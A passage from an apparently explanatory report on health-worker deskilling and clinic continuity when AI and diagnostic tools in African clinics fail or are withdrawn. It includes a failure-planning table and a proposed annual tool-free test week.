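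How losing a tool affects patients depends on what staff could do before they had it. If a Kenyan clinical officer loses an LLM that comments on notes, patients still see a clinical officer and get roughly the care they had before the tool, perhaps a little worse if the officer's habits have slipped or better if the officer has learned. If a midwife loses the software that dates pregnancies, the scans stop. The five Ugandan nurses could go on screening as long as they had a working probe.

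| What fails | For how long | What the clinic needs |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity or internet | Hours or days | Paper forms, and staff who have recently done the task unaided |
| Probe, camera or laptop | Weeks or months | A spare, a repair contract and somewhere to send patients meanwhile |
| Subscription | Until somebody pays | Notice in the contract, and its own records and scores in a form that other software can read |
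| Grant | Permanently | Posts in the ministry's own budget, or staff trained to do the task without the tool |

For experienced staff, the harm after withdrawal may be limited. On the colonoscopy figures above, it would take 32 months of finding six points fewer to cancel out two years of finding eight points more, and the Norwegian doctors were close to their starting level after the software was removed. The risk is greater for workers hired while the tool was in use, because they have no earlier skill level to return to. If their supervisors also learned the job with the tool, nobody in the clinic can teach them to work without it.

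Ministries rarely find out in advance whether staff can still screen patients without the tool. They could test this by switching it off for one planned week a year, with a specialist available by phone, and counting how many patients staff screen and refer correctly. If screening stops altogether that week, the ministry has to budget for the tool permanently or train staff to screen without it.
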